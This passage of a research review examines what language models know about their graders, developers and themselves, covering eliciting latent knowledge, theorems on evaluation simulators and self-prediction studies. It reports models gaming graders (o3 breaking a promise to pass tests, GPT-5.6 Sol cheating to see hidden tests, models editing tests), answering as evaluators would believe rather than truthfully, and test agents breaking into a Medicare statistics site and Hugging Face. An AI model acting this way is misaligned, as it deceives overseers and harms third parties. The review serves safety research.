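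Højmark and colleagues tested whether the later version had simply learned the documents better. They used harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks, and set four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law) against each other in pairs. They compared log-odds, ln(R ÷ (1 − R)), instead of rates because some rates were already close to 0% or 100% and had little room to move. Better learning of the documents should have widened the gap for every pair. Averaged over 14 programming tests, however, the gap grew during training for every pair that included the grader and changed comparatively little for the others.

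The researchers also tested the method on models they had trained, each to please a single party, and it usually identified the right one. The exception was a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. The researchers attribute this to the model's training, which had favoured the grader to begin with. That is plausible, but it means the method has not been clearly shown to work on a model that puts users first.

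In one chain of thought, the late version of o3 distinguished its developers from its grader. It recalled from the documents that OpenAI's leadership treats a broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that the grader runs automatic tests on the code, which would fail if the model honestly gave up, and it broke its promise. If the chain of thought reflects what drove the choice, the model knew what its developers were supposed to want but acted on what it thought the grader would check.

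The researchers chose the beliefs and made many of them deliberately false, such as the belief that OpenAI's leadership requires double quotation marks, so the study does not show whether models are right about real graders. It measured how much a belief about the grader affects behaviour, and that effect is a reason to care whether such beliefs are accurate. A model trying to please its grader could behave badly because it is wrong about what the grader rewards.

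Models can also try to find out what a grader checks instead of guessing. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model cheated to get information about a task's hidden tests. It was right that hidden tests existed, and anything it learned about them would be better evidence of what the grader rewarded than a guess.

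## Answering truthfully or as the evaluator would believe

If a model knows what its evaluators can check, it can tell them what they will accept, whether or not it is true. This matters most when people ask about things they cannot see for themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of training a model to report what it knows in such cases, where its knowledge is "latent", or hidden from the people who ask.

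### The diamond and the camera

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted footage, and the system searches for plans whose footage they will like. Many plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. A plan that swaps the diamond for a fake looks as good to them as one that stops the thief.

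The predictor could not have predicted the footage correctly without registering the swap in some form. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on cases simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers honestly in harder cases.

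This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words. A human simulator takes the predicted footage and works out what a person watching it would believe. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from the organisation that published the original report, compares their answers to the question about the pedestal:

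| | Diamond safe | Diamond stolen, camera hacked to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Yes | No |
| Human simulator | Yes | Yes |

A human simulator is like someone who, when asked where Sally's sandwich is, always says where Sally thinks it is. It has to predict the evaluator's beliefs accurately, but it doesn't have to notice when they are false, because it can predict them from the footage alone. So it may lack the most useful kind of second-order knowledge, such as knowing that the evaluator does not know the diamond is gone.

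A wrong answer could also be an honest mistake. Christiano and colleagues count it as a failure to report knowledge only if the model understands the question, the answer is plainly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. The last condition is most likely to hold when a model correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event happened.

### Why training can favour the simulator

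Suppose an evaluator labels 1,000 training questions about the diamond and gets 50 wrong. A truthful model matches 950 of the labels, while a model that always gives the evaluator's answer matches all 1,000, so training will favour the second model. If the evaluator makes no mistakes, both models match every label, and their scores won't lead training to favour either.

The first of these results assumes that the simulator can predict all 50 mistakes. If the evaluator sometimes presses the wrong button at random, nobody can predict when, and the truth remains the best guess at the label. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes noisy mistakes from learnable ones.

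Suppose all 50 mistakes come from 80 questions with dim footage. The diamond is gone in all 80, but the evaluator thinks she sees it in 50. Even if the model cannot tell which 50, it can learn that "yes" is the more likely label when the footage is dim. Answering "yes" to all 80 matches 50 labels, while the truthful "no" matches 30, so the simulator now matches 970 labels overall, compared with 950 for answering truthfully. If dim footage had fooled the evaluator only 30 times out of 80, the truthful answer would have matched more labels.

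Christiano and colleagues suggest ways to reduce such mistakes. Evaluators could penalise only answers they are confident are wrong, and another AI could point out how the evaluators might be mistaken, so that they withhold judgement in doubtful cases. These measures could remove the simulator's advantage, but the tie at 1,000 would remain.

### Two theorems about feedback

Friedl and colleagues turn these arguments into theorems. They represent the world as a diagram of variables that influence one another, including the agent's answer, the evaluator's judgement and the score. An answer y to a question about a variable Y is honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable:

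Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = y′ | o) for every possible answer y′

Here o is everything the agent observes, and the probabilities are the agent's own. An honest answer can be false. A football referee who relies on a 99% accurate linesman is honest when he repeats the linesman's call, even when the call is wrong.

The evaluator awards a point if the agent's answer matches her best guess. An agent is "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected score in every set of conditions considered. Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for an agent that reports the evaluator's best guess, because the evaluator may be a program.

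**Theorem 5.1.** If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator, and so is dishonest.

An evaluator's mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the answer most likely to be true differs from the one the evaluator is most likely to judge true. The agent then gets the highest expected score only by giving the evaluator's answer, so an agent that answers honestly is not robustly capable.

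**Theorem 5.2.** Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other conditions. If the training method is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

The second theorem shows only that this may happen, not how likely it is. "Indifferent" means that, for all the developers know, the method could produce any of these agents, so the premise already contains much of the conclusion. But the theorem does show that perfect feedback alone does not guarantee honesty.

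Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The problem would probably be harder without these assumptions. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, identifies the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Theorem 5.1 also assumes that the agent's answer affects only its score, and that the best way to answer depends on the conditions.

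Other assumptions leave more room for a practical method:

- **The agent earns the highest possible score.** Real models fall short of this, and may learn to tell the truth without learning every exception the evaluator makes. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite earlier experiments in which strong models learned from a weaker model's answers and avoided some of its errors, though not all.
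- **The developers cannot tell which agent training will produce.** Experiments could show that some training methods tend to produce honest agents. Developers could also add a penalty that makes simulators less likely.
- **Feedback depends only on what the agent does.** Developers could also use its activations, for instance with probes like those that read what Noor believed about the milk.

The last of these requires that the truth be readable from the model's activations while it answers falsely. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) considers models that can answer as a truthful or an untruthful character. One of its hypotheses is that each character's knowledge is readable whichever character is answering. Another is that it is readable only when that character is present, in which case a probe would find nothing to contradict the false answer.

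### Penalties that might favour the truth

The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for training methods that would produce the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and found a counterexample to each of the main families. One family would penalise a reporter whose internal workings help another program predict what people believe, since a human simulator must contain information about those beliefs. But the penalty would miss a reporter that contained this information in scrambled form.

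Another proposal would penalise sudden changes in the answers. Suppose a thief puts up a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond, and does it faster at each attempt. At the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames, so the footage shows nothing odd. A direct translator would answer "gone" for both the ninth and tenth attempts. A human simulator would switch from "gone" to "safe", although almost nothing about the theft has changed. However, it is hard to measure how much has changed. If the predictor stored its conclusions as sentences, inserting the word "not" would barely change its activations but would greatly change what they represent.

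Christiano and colleagues also describe a statistical sign of a simulator that people could check for without knowing whether any particular diamond was safe. Suppose that whenever a plan reads a certain part of the computer's memory, it has a 49% chance of tampering with the camera and, independently, a 1% chance of stopping the thief. The diamond then looks safe about half the time. People can see that the plan reads this memory but don't know why it matters, so they think tampering and a successful defence are equally likely explanations.

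| Share of cases | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Reports tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Reports that the diamond is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Reports both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Expected for both if the two are unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |

The simulator reports tampering and safety together far less often than would happen by chance, because a person who has found one explanation for the footage no longer needs the other. Penalising this pattern would favour the translator, unless a more elaborate simulator learned to detect such patterns and adjust its answers to hide them.

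These counterexamples show only that the proposals could fail. Christiano and colleagues look for methods that would work in the worst case, so they reject a method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. A penalty that a sufficiently elaborate simulator could evade might still work on the models that developers train.

### Describing the evaluator to the model

Harris and colleagues keep the faulty feedback but tell the model about the faults. In their method, evaluation-conditioned training, each training prompt includes a label describing the evaluator who will score the answer. In deployment, the label describes an ideal evaluator instead. They hope the model will have learned to answer as the described evaluator would want, so that describing a better evaluator will produce better answers.

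They tried this on two small open-weight models. In each experiment, they compared it with training without labels and with training on shuffled labels, which contained no reliable information about the evaluator.

The first experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B on political writing that another model had produced from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. Each text's label named its viewpoint. In testing, the label described an unbiased evaluator, which had not appeared in training. Another model judged whether Llama treated opposing requests on the same topic equally well.

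| | Even-handed |
|---|---|
| No labels in training | 49.8% |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 64.8% |
| No training on the biased writing | 82.0% |

The correct labels undid a little under half of the damage from the biased writing. The original model did even better when just told to be unbiased, though it refused requests more often. The method would be useful mainly to developers who need the training for another purpose and cannot remove the bias from it.

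In the second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. Half of the answers were wrong. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, where s varied from 0.5 to 1.5. A label presented s as the evaluator's "suggestibility", on a scale where 1.5 was 100%. For testing, the label was set to 0%.

Accuracy averaged 73.8% with correct labels, 51.5% without labels and 48.4% with shuffled labels. But Harris and colleagues ran the training nine times with different random starting points, and in three of those runs the model kept agreeing with users almost regardless of the label.

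The points system also makes this test less demanding than it appears. Accepting a wrong answer earned more points than rejecting it only when s was above 1, meaning a label above 67%. Training used labels from 33% to 100%, so telling the truth already earned more points in about half of the prompts. Training had therefore already rewarded the behaviour that the new 0% label required. Without labels, accepting and rejecting a wrong answer earned the same on average, so the points gave little incentive to stop agreeing.

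This experiment didn't test latent knowledge either, because anyone can check a one-digit sum. The diamond example would require a label such as "this evaluator can see everything in the vault", even though no evaluator in training could. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might discount such a label and answer as its evaluators in training would believe. They expect models to take the labels at least somewhat seriously, but say they are uncertain. GPT-5.5's suspicion of a prompt that told it what its grader wanted is a reason to share that uncertainty.

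### A model of the evaluator or a habit of pleasing

Training a model on people's approval also rewards errors they don't notice. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported that such training made people with limited time more likely to accept the model's wrong answers. Critics who examined the study's code have since disputed the result.

Even if the result holds, it would not show that the model knew what people would miss. If evaluators skim long programs and overlook the bugs in them, reinforcement learning will favour long programs even if the model has no information about how evaluators read.

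Qwen2.5-7B seems to have had a habit of this kind before Harris and colleagues trained it. It wrongly accepted the user's sum in 47.4% of cases. This appears to be a share of all cases, only half of which involved a wrong sum, so the model accepted nearly every wrong sum. Inability to add probably doesn't explain this, since the model learned to reject many wrong sums in the successful runs.

The model trained with correct labels accepted more wrong sums when the evaluator was labeled as more suggestible. The models trained without labels or with shuffled ones accepted wrong sums at a high rate regardless of the label. So the first model's agreement was no longer fixed. But the label was a single number that tracked how much agreement was rewarded, and a model can learn to respond to that number without any idea of what a suggestible person believes.

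The political experiment is better evidence that a model can use the meaning of a description, because the "unbiased" label was new and written in words. Højmark and colleagues' results with o3 also support this, since the model's honesty depended heavily on what it had read about its grader. But all of these experiments varied what the evaluator wanted or rewarded, not what she knew.

The same ambiguity affects the diamond example. A reporter that outputs "yes" whenever the footage shows a diamond gives the same answers as a human simulator in both columns of the first table, without representing anyone's beliefs. If a guard phoned the evaluator to say that the diamond was gone, this reporter would still output "yes", while a simulator that took account of the call would switch to "no".

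Researchers could run a similar test on current models by asking a model to write a program and report any faults in it, and choosing cases where the program has a bug that the model can identify when asked directly. The instructions and reward would stay the same, but one prompt would say that the evaluator will run a test that exposes the bug, and another that she will run an equally thorough test of a different part of the program. A model with a general habit of pleasing strict evaluators should report the bug equally often in both cases. If it reported the bug mainly when the evaluator would find it anyway, that would be evidence that it was taking into account what she would know.

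## What a model can know of its developers' knowledge

Suppose a user catches a model cheating on a programming task by editing the tests its code must pass, and asks whether its developers know it does this. The model might reply, "Yes, my developers know that I cheat on tests." This is a claim of second-order knowledge, and its reliability depends on what evidence the model could have about what its developers know.

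### Where the evidence could come from

Published documents are a model's best source on what its developers know. A company that describes a fault in a system card knows about the fault by then, and a model trained on the card can learn that the company knows. But companies usually finish a model's system card around the time they release the model, which is too late for its pre-training. So most of what a model has read about its developers' findings is about earlier models.

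Companies also write guidance for the models themselves, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026). The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave and is meant to give Claude a thorough understanding of its situation. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that discussion of the document will spread so widely through training data that future models will know if Anthropic changes it. Models could plausibly learn about a published change this way, but not about reasons that Anthropic keeps to itself.

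The guidance a company writes for its model is better evidence of what the company wants than of what it has found. For example, Anthropic writes that training may have given Claude flawed values without Claude being aware of them. A model that has learned this passage can know that Anthropic considers such flaws possible, but not whether Anthropic has found any. In the same document, Anthropic advises Claude to be cautious if it finds evidence of fraud while working for a business, partly because it may not know "whether other parties are already aware". A model that notices a fault in itself may likewise not know whether its developer is already aware of it.

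A model can get newer information from what someone writes in the prompt or from a web search. But a user can type "Anthropic has confirmed that you cheat on tests" whether or not it is true, and the model usually can't ask Anthropic. A statement on Anthropic's website is much stronger evidence.

A model can guess what its developers know from how companies usually work. *Self-Cognition in Large Language Models* (2024) includes an answer from an older model saying, in general terms, that developers test a trained model on separate data and analyse the results. From this, a model could reasonably guess that its developers have noticed any fault that shows up often in tests. But it would make much the same guess about every such fault, so it couldn't tell which ones the developers had found and which they had missed.

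None of this evidence covers findings that a company keeps private, and a model can learn about findings made after its training only if they appear in its prompt. For example, Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May 2026, models that OpenAI was testing had found a way onto the open internet, and that a team inside the company noticed. OpenAI published this in August, after its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In June, a model with only public information could at best have guessed that OpenAI knew its models had reached the internet.

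### The argument from factivity

Let c stand for "this model cheats on tests", M for the model and D for its developers. Because "know" is factive,

KₘK_Dc → K_Dc → c

This suggests an argument that no model can know what the one in the example claims to know:

1. The developers know that the model cheats only if it does cheat.
2. The model can know that they know this only if it also knows that it cheats.
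3. It can know that it cheats only by introspection.
4. Models cannot introspect reliably enough to know this.
5. So the model cannot know that its developers know that it cheats.

Premise 1 follows from the meaning of "know". Premise 2 is reasonable, since anyone who knows that the developers know c can infer c in one step. But Premise 2 doesn't require the model to find out about the cheating before it finds out that the developers know. If a reliable friend says that Ann knows the shop closes at six, the listener learns from that one remark both the closing time and that Ann knows it.

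The first two premises also limit how confident a model should be:

P(K_Dc) = P(c) × P(K_Dc | c)

If a model estimates a 60% chance that it cheats, and a 50% chance that its developers would know if it did, it should estimate a 30% chance that they know it cheats. An estimate of 80% would be inconsistent with the first estimate, because the developers can know that the model cheats only if it does. Researchers can check for this mistake without seeing the company's records.

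Premise 3 is the weak one. A patient can learn from a letter about her blood test that she has high cholesterol, which she cannot feel, and that her doctor knows. Similarly, a model could learn from a published audit both that it cheats and that its developers know. Premise 4 has some support, since models often predict their own behaviour poorly, but that matters less if the model can read about its behaviour instead.

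A model can learn from an audit what its developers know about it only if the audit is about that same model, and it may be able to identify itself only from its system prompt. Its behaviour must also not have changed since the audit, though companies often try to fix the faults they report. Finally, the audit must be correct, because if the auditors mistook an honest workaround for cheating, a model that trusts them will be wrong about both itself and its developers' knowledge.

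So the argument does not rule out such knowledge. It is more persuasive about unpublished findings, where the model would need some other evidence that it cheats. Even with perfect introspection, the model would learn only that it cheats, not whether anyone at the company had noticed.

A model can avoid the problem by making a weaker claim, such as "My developers know whether I cheat on tests." This can be true even if the model never cheats, and good evidence that the company tests carefully for cheating would support it. "My developers don't know that I cheat" is harder to support, because it normally implies that the model does cheat and that nobody responsible has found out. The model can seldom check whether anyone has found out.

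### What OpenAI knew in July 2026

A breach of an Australian government website in 2026 shows how a sensible inference about a developer's knowledge can be wrong. In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. It asked the model to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (IT-Online, 2026), which quotes the company's statement, reports that the model had trouble finding the figure. The model then got into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, ran commands there and retrieved internal files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model opened anyone's medical records.

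Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, mainly from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Services Australia is the government agency that runs the website.

| Date (2026, Australian time) | Event | Did OpenAI know of the breach? | Did Services Australia? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent enters the website | No | No |
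| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, after which it begins reviewing earlier runs | No | No |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | Yes | No |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, where nobody notices | Yes | No |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | Yes | It had been told |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the weakness OpenAI described exists | Yes | Yes |

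At least by OpenAI's account of its own review, the claim "My developer knows that I opened these files" would therefore have been false throughout July. A model could still have made a good case for it, because OpenAI keeps records of what its models do in training and looks for misbehaviour, and breaking into a government website is serious. But the record of the breach was among billions of training and evaluation runs, and a company does not know what is in a record that nobody has read.

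In May, by contrast, a team at OpenAI noticed when models reached the internet. An agent that claimed in both cases that OpenAI knew what it had done would have been right about the internet access and wrong about the Medicare files. The agent could not have told the two cases apart unless it had some sign that a person was reading its logs. Nor could it have known in July that OpenAI did not know about the files, although that was true. OpenAI has since changed its monitoring and says the new system would detect such activity and alert its staff, so a model that had learned how slow OpenAI was in June could now wrongly claim that OpenAI did not know what it had done.

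Whether a company knows something also depends on which people there are meant. If one team at OpenAI notices something, "OpenAI knows" may be true for legal purposes even though the people planning the next test have never heard of it.

Whether a developer knew about an incident also depends on which detail is in question. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords. It later said the model had retrieved credentials. Unless OpenAI meant different things by the word, it knew about the breach for weeks before it knew about the credentials.

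OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, now describes both the breach and the company's discovery of it. A model trained on that page would have good grounds for saying that OpenAI knows an earlier model broke into the website. It could not conclude that OpenAI knows the same about the newly trained model, because the page describes an internal model that was never meant for release.

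### The nearest tests

Researchers have tested some of the abilities a model would need to make such claims. The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), the dataset's tasks include reporting facts about their training, recognising text they wrote and following instructions that depend on knowing what they are. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes one part as covering whether models recognise when they are being evaluated. A model that can say what it is has a better chance of telling whether an audit applies to it. But these tasks concern facts about the model, and a model could get all of them right without knowing which of those facts its developers had discovered.

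It is also unclear how well the dataset measures situational awareness. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that scores on it correlate moderately with scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. A model might do well partly because its training data included more text about language models. The review calls the evidence on situational awareness conflicted, since a model that seems to know its own situation may be recognising a familiar benchmark or repeating learned phrases.

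In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) examined how firmly models hold beliefs that researchers have given them. They gave Llama 3.3 70B 24 false facts, one at a time. Some were plausible (Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join the BRICS group of countries) and others were absurd (gravity weakens with the cube of distance). In one version, they put the false fact in the system prompt. In another, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents supporting it, mixed with as many ordinary web pages.

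Both methods got the model to use the false facts in its work. For example, when told that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, it could carry the error into a recipe. Slocum and colleagues also challenged these beliefs. In one test, they told the model that its training had included something false and that it should reason from first principles. In another, they had a second model argue with it. The model often gave up beliefs from the prompt but kept most of those from the documents, except for some of the absurd ones. In a similar experiment with Qwen3-32B, reasoning for longer made almost no difference.

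None of the false facts in the main experiments were about AI companies. But a false claim about what a company knows is usually more like the one about Indonesia than the one about gravity, because nothing in basic science contradicts it. If enough documents in a model's training data said that its developers had discovered some fault, the model would probably believe and defend the claim, whether or not it was true. Højmark and colleagues have already changed how o3 behaves with invented documents about OpenAI's leadership and grader. So a model's firm insistence that its developers know something is poor evidence that they do.

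The other relevant study concerns people whom models recognise. Some coding tools put the user's email address in the prompt, and Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues used this in 2026 to make Claude models respond as if particular people were using them. They compared 280 identities, including 70 well-known people in AI and 70 invented people with the same employers. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given famous users' names and professional backgrounds, it could recall specific public achievements for 61% to 71% of those users.

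Recognizing a user also changed the models' answers to questions unrelated to that user. In one task, Claude Sonnet 5 predicted what it would do in an ethical dilemma and rated its confidence in that prediction. Its confidence was 1.4 percentage points lower on average for the well-known AI figures than for ordinary users, and 5 points lower for Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training at Anthropic.

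Two other results count against the idea that Claude was more cautious with Askell because she knows more than most users about how it behaves. Her name also lowered confidence in nearly all of the 24 models that Zhong and colleagues tested, including models from companies where she does not work. For GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, the largest overall shift came from the name of Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who had no part in building it. These names may simply be associated with text in which people question what AI systems say about themselves. The researchers did not ask the models what any of these people knew, so the study cannot settle the question.

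### What a benchmark would need

No published benchmark appears to score models on what their developers know. Building one would require a dated record of what a company had found out, who there knew it and when. Someone independent would have to keep the record private until testing was over, because if the company published it first, later models could learn the answers in training.

The record would also have to include true facts that the company did *not* know, or a model that always answered "they know" would get full marks. The company can't list these facts at the time, but reviews can reveal them later, as OpenAI's did. Outside researchers could also supply them by finding a fault in a model and waiting a week before reporting it. During that week, as far as anyone can tell, the company doesn't know about the fault.

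For each fact, the benchmark could ask the model whether it is true, whether the company knows the answer, and whether the company knows that it is true. Scoring these separately would show whether a wrong answer came from a mistake about the model or about the company. Researchers should also score published and private findings separately, because a model could do well on the published ones by recalling its training data.

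A test of what a model knows about its developers' knowledge would also need comparisons. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares some recent research on deceptive AI to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Those studies relied heavily on impressive anecdotes until Herbert Terrace reviewed video recordings and found that trainers had unknowingly prompted his chimpanzee Nim's signs. The paper recommends using control conditions and stating clearly which more mundane explanations a study has to rule out.

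A model may simply say that its developers know about any fault that sounds serious. To test this, researchers could give Claude, another company's model and a person the same questions about Anthropic and the same documents. If Claude did no better than the others, there would be no reason to think it had gained any extra knowledge of what Anthropic knows from being made by Anthropic.

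## Knowledge of oneself compared with knowledge of others

Comparing Claude's answers about Anthropic with other models' answers would show whether Claude has any special knowledge of its developer. A similar comparison can test what a model knows about itself. Suppose a model says it would refuse to help forge an invoice, then refuses when asked. Its prediction was correct, but most assistants refuse such requests, so another model could have made the same prediction about it.

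*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) lists three possible sources of a correct self-report: internal access, cues in the prompt, and general knowledge of how language models behave. A model's accuracy about itself can't show which source it used. Researchers can learn more by also asking the model about other agents, or by asking other models about it. If an outsider with the same information is just as accurate about the model, the self-report gives no evidence of privileged access, a way of knowing that outsiders don't have.

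The comparison also matters for knowledge of other people, to the extent that models judge them by analogy with themselves.

### A game of asking and telling

Most false-belief tests keep the model outside the story, but *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) makes it one of the characters. The model is player A in a text-based game, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Players in a room know everything that happens there, while players outside learn only who enters or leaves. Each scene ends with an announcement that one player will have to say what is in a certain container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before the player answers, the model can give up half a point to ask another player what a container holds or to tell another player what it holds. It can also pass without losing any points.

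In one scene, all four players are in the room when C puts an apple in the box. The model then leaves and learns that it will have to say what is in the box. It should ask B, because the others are still inside and could have moved the apple. GPT-5 passed instead of asking when it had to answer without written reasoning. When it could reason first, it noted that the others might have moved things and asked B.

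The best action depends on who has to answer and what that player saw:

| Who must answer | What happened | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| The model | It saw the apple go into the box and stayed in the room | Pass |
| The model | It saw the apple go into the box and left while the others stayed | Ask B |
| B | B saw the apple go into the box and stayed in the room | Pass |
| B | B left, and D then replaced the apple with a ball | Tell B |

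Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 each scored 98.3% on scenes about what B knew and exactly 50% on scenes about what they themselves knew. A model that always chose the same action in one of these tasks would score 50%, so the two models probably passed every time, as if they always knew what was in the container. No model scored much above chance on its own knowledge without written reasoning, and newer models did no better than older ones.

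According to Ackerman, the most recent models match or exceed people on the scenes about others. But the human scores come from ten people, recruited through Slack channels about AI alignment, who saw each scene once. Ackerman suspects these participants were more intelligent and attentive than average, and uses their results only to show that the scenes are clear and that people can do the tasks. The participants did about equally well on their own knowledge and on other players'.

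Because of the payoffs, a pass is harder to interpret than it seems from the scoring. If p is the chance that the apple is still in the box, passing earns p points on average. Asking earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points if B tells the truth. Asking is therefore better only when p is below 0.5, so a model that thought the apple was probably still in the box would be right to pass, even if it knew it couldn't be certain.

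The payoffs can't be the whole explanation, because the models also judged B's knowledge more accurately than their own when asked directly. In a second experiment, Ackerman asked six of the models whether they knew for certain what the container held, and whether B did, again without letting them reason first. On average, they were right about B 95.0% of the time and about themselves 61.5% of the time. Scores on their own knowledge ranged from 50% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 77.5% for Gemini 3 Flash.

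Models can act on their own ignorance. When Ackerman replaced the story with a list of what each player knew, including a reminder that things can happen while the model is out of the room, seven models' average score on their own knowledge rose from 53.2% to 91.9%.

But the scenes about the model and the scenes about B also differ in how easy the ignorance is to spot. When B is ignorant, the text describes the swap that B missed, but when the model is ignorant, the text describes no change, and the model has to remember that the rules hide events from players outside the room. Some of the gap may therefore arise because it is hard to notice that information could be missing. A fairer comparison would make B's ignorance as hard to spot as the model's by having the two leave the room together while C and D stay, and then asking about each of the two who left.

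When they could write out their reasoning, several recent models also matched human performance on tasks about their own knowledge. They did better when their reasoning called the player "I" instead of "you", though the models that used "I" the most would often state repeatedly that they knew the answer.

### Predicting one's own answers

The prompt in Ackerman's game contains everything a model needs to work out what its character knows, so the model doesn't have to introspect. It may have to introspect to predict its own behaviour, because the prompt may contain no evidence of how it tends to behave.

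Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) reported an early positive result in *Looking Inward*. They asked a model to predict a property of the answer it would give to a question, such as whether its next number in the sequence 1, 4, 6 would be odd or even. The model had to predict without writing out any reasoning. They then asked it the original question in a separate session and compared its answer with the prediction.

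Models were poor at this at first, so Binder and colleagues fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour. They also fine-tuned a different model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If self-prediction relied only on patterns in those examples, both should have learned it about equally well. These are the results on kinds of question that were not in the training examples:

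| | Predicting Llama 3.1 70B | Predicting GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model predicted it, so the difference can't be because one of them was better at prediction in general. More examples probably wouldn't have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000.

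Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts a property of its own answer by simulating the answer internally and then reading off the property. To test whether a model's predictions change when its behaviour does, they took the GPT-4o model they had trained to predict itself and trained it further on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered other questions. Where its answer had changed, its predictions matched the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7%, although it had received no new training in predicting itself.

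*Looking Inward* also reports failures. Models did no better than guessing the most common result when the answer was long, for instance when predicting the main character's name in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would give in when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. A user might care more about whether a model gives in than about whether a number is odd.

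Even the successes may not involve introspection. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models trained on different data may differ in ways that give each an advantage in predicting itself. For example, Llama may learn behaviour like its own more easily from examples. Testing in both directions doesn't rule this out, because the same could be true of GPT-4o. A closely related model would be a better comparison than an unrelated one.

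Newer models still make simple mistakes when predicting their own behaviour. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered 623 to a short maths problem. When Zeng and colleagues added a misleading fact to the problem, GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine out of ten attempts and Gemini in all ten. Yet when asked, both models said the added fact would not change their answer. In another test, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92% chance that it would use one of Python's built-in functions in a short program, but it did so in only one of five attempts.

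Zeng and colleagues compare each model with a rule that always predicts that model's usual behaviour. Current models beat such a rule on some tasks, and reinforcement learning improved their scores. But tests across models gave no consistent evidence that the improvement came from privileged access.

### Predicting which answers will be right

Whether a model will answer a question correctly depends on the facts as well as on its behaviour, so a model could predict perfectly that it will answer "Vienna" and still not know whether Vienna is right. But predicting which questions a model will get right is close to predicting what it knows, in the lightweight sense of "know". A model that predicts this about another model is using second-order knowledge.

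In *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B predicted whether their own and each other's answers to questions from the academic test MMLU were correct. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned each model on either its own past results or the other's, then tested it on new questions. In one version, the prompt included the answer being judged. In the other, it included only the question and the name of the model that had answered it.

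Removing the answer matters because a model that can see it can check whether it is correct. If Qwen knows more than Llama, it can spot Llama's mistakes better than Llama can, even if it could not have predicted which questions Llama would find hard. A model that sees only the question has to judge whether Qwen or Llama can answer it.

The table gives the AUROC, which here measures how well the forecasts separate questions answered correctly from those answered incorrectly (0.5 is chance).

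| Forecast by | About | Answer shown | Answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.838 | 0.763 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.784 | 0.732 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.875 | 0.753 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.788 | 0.747 |

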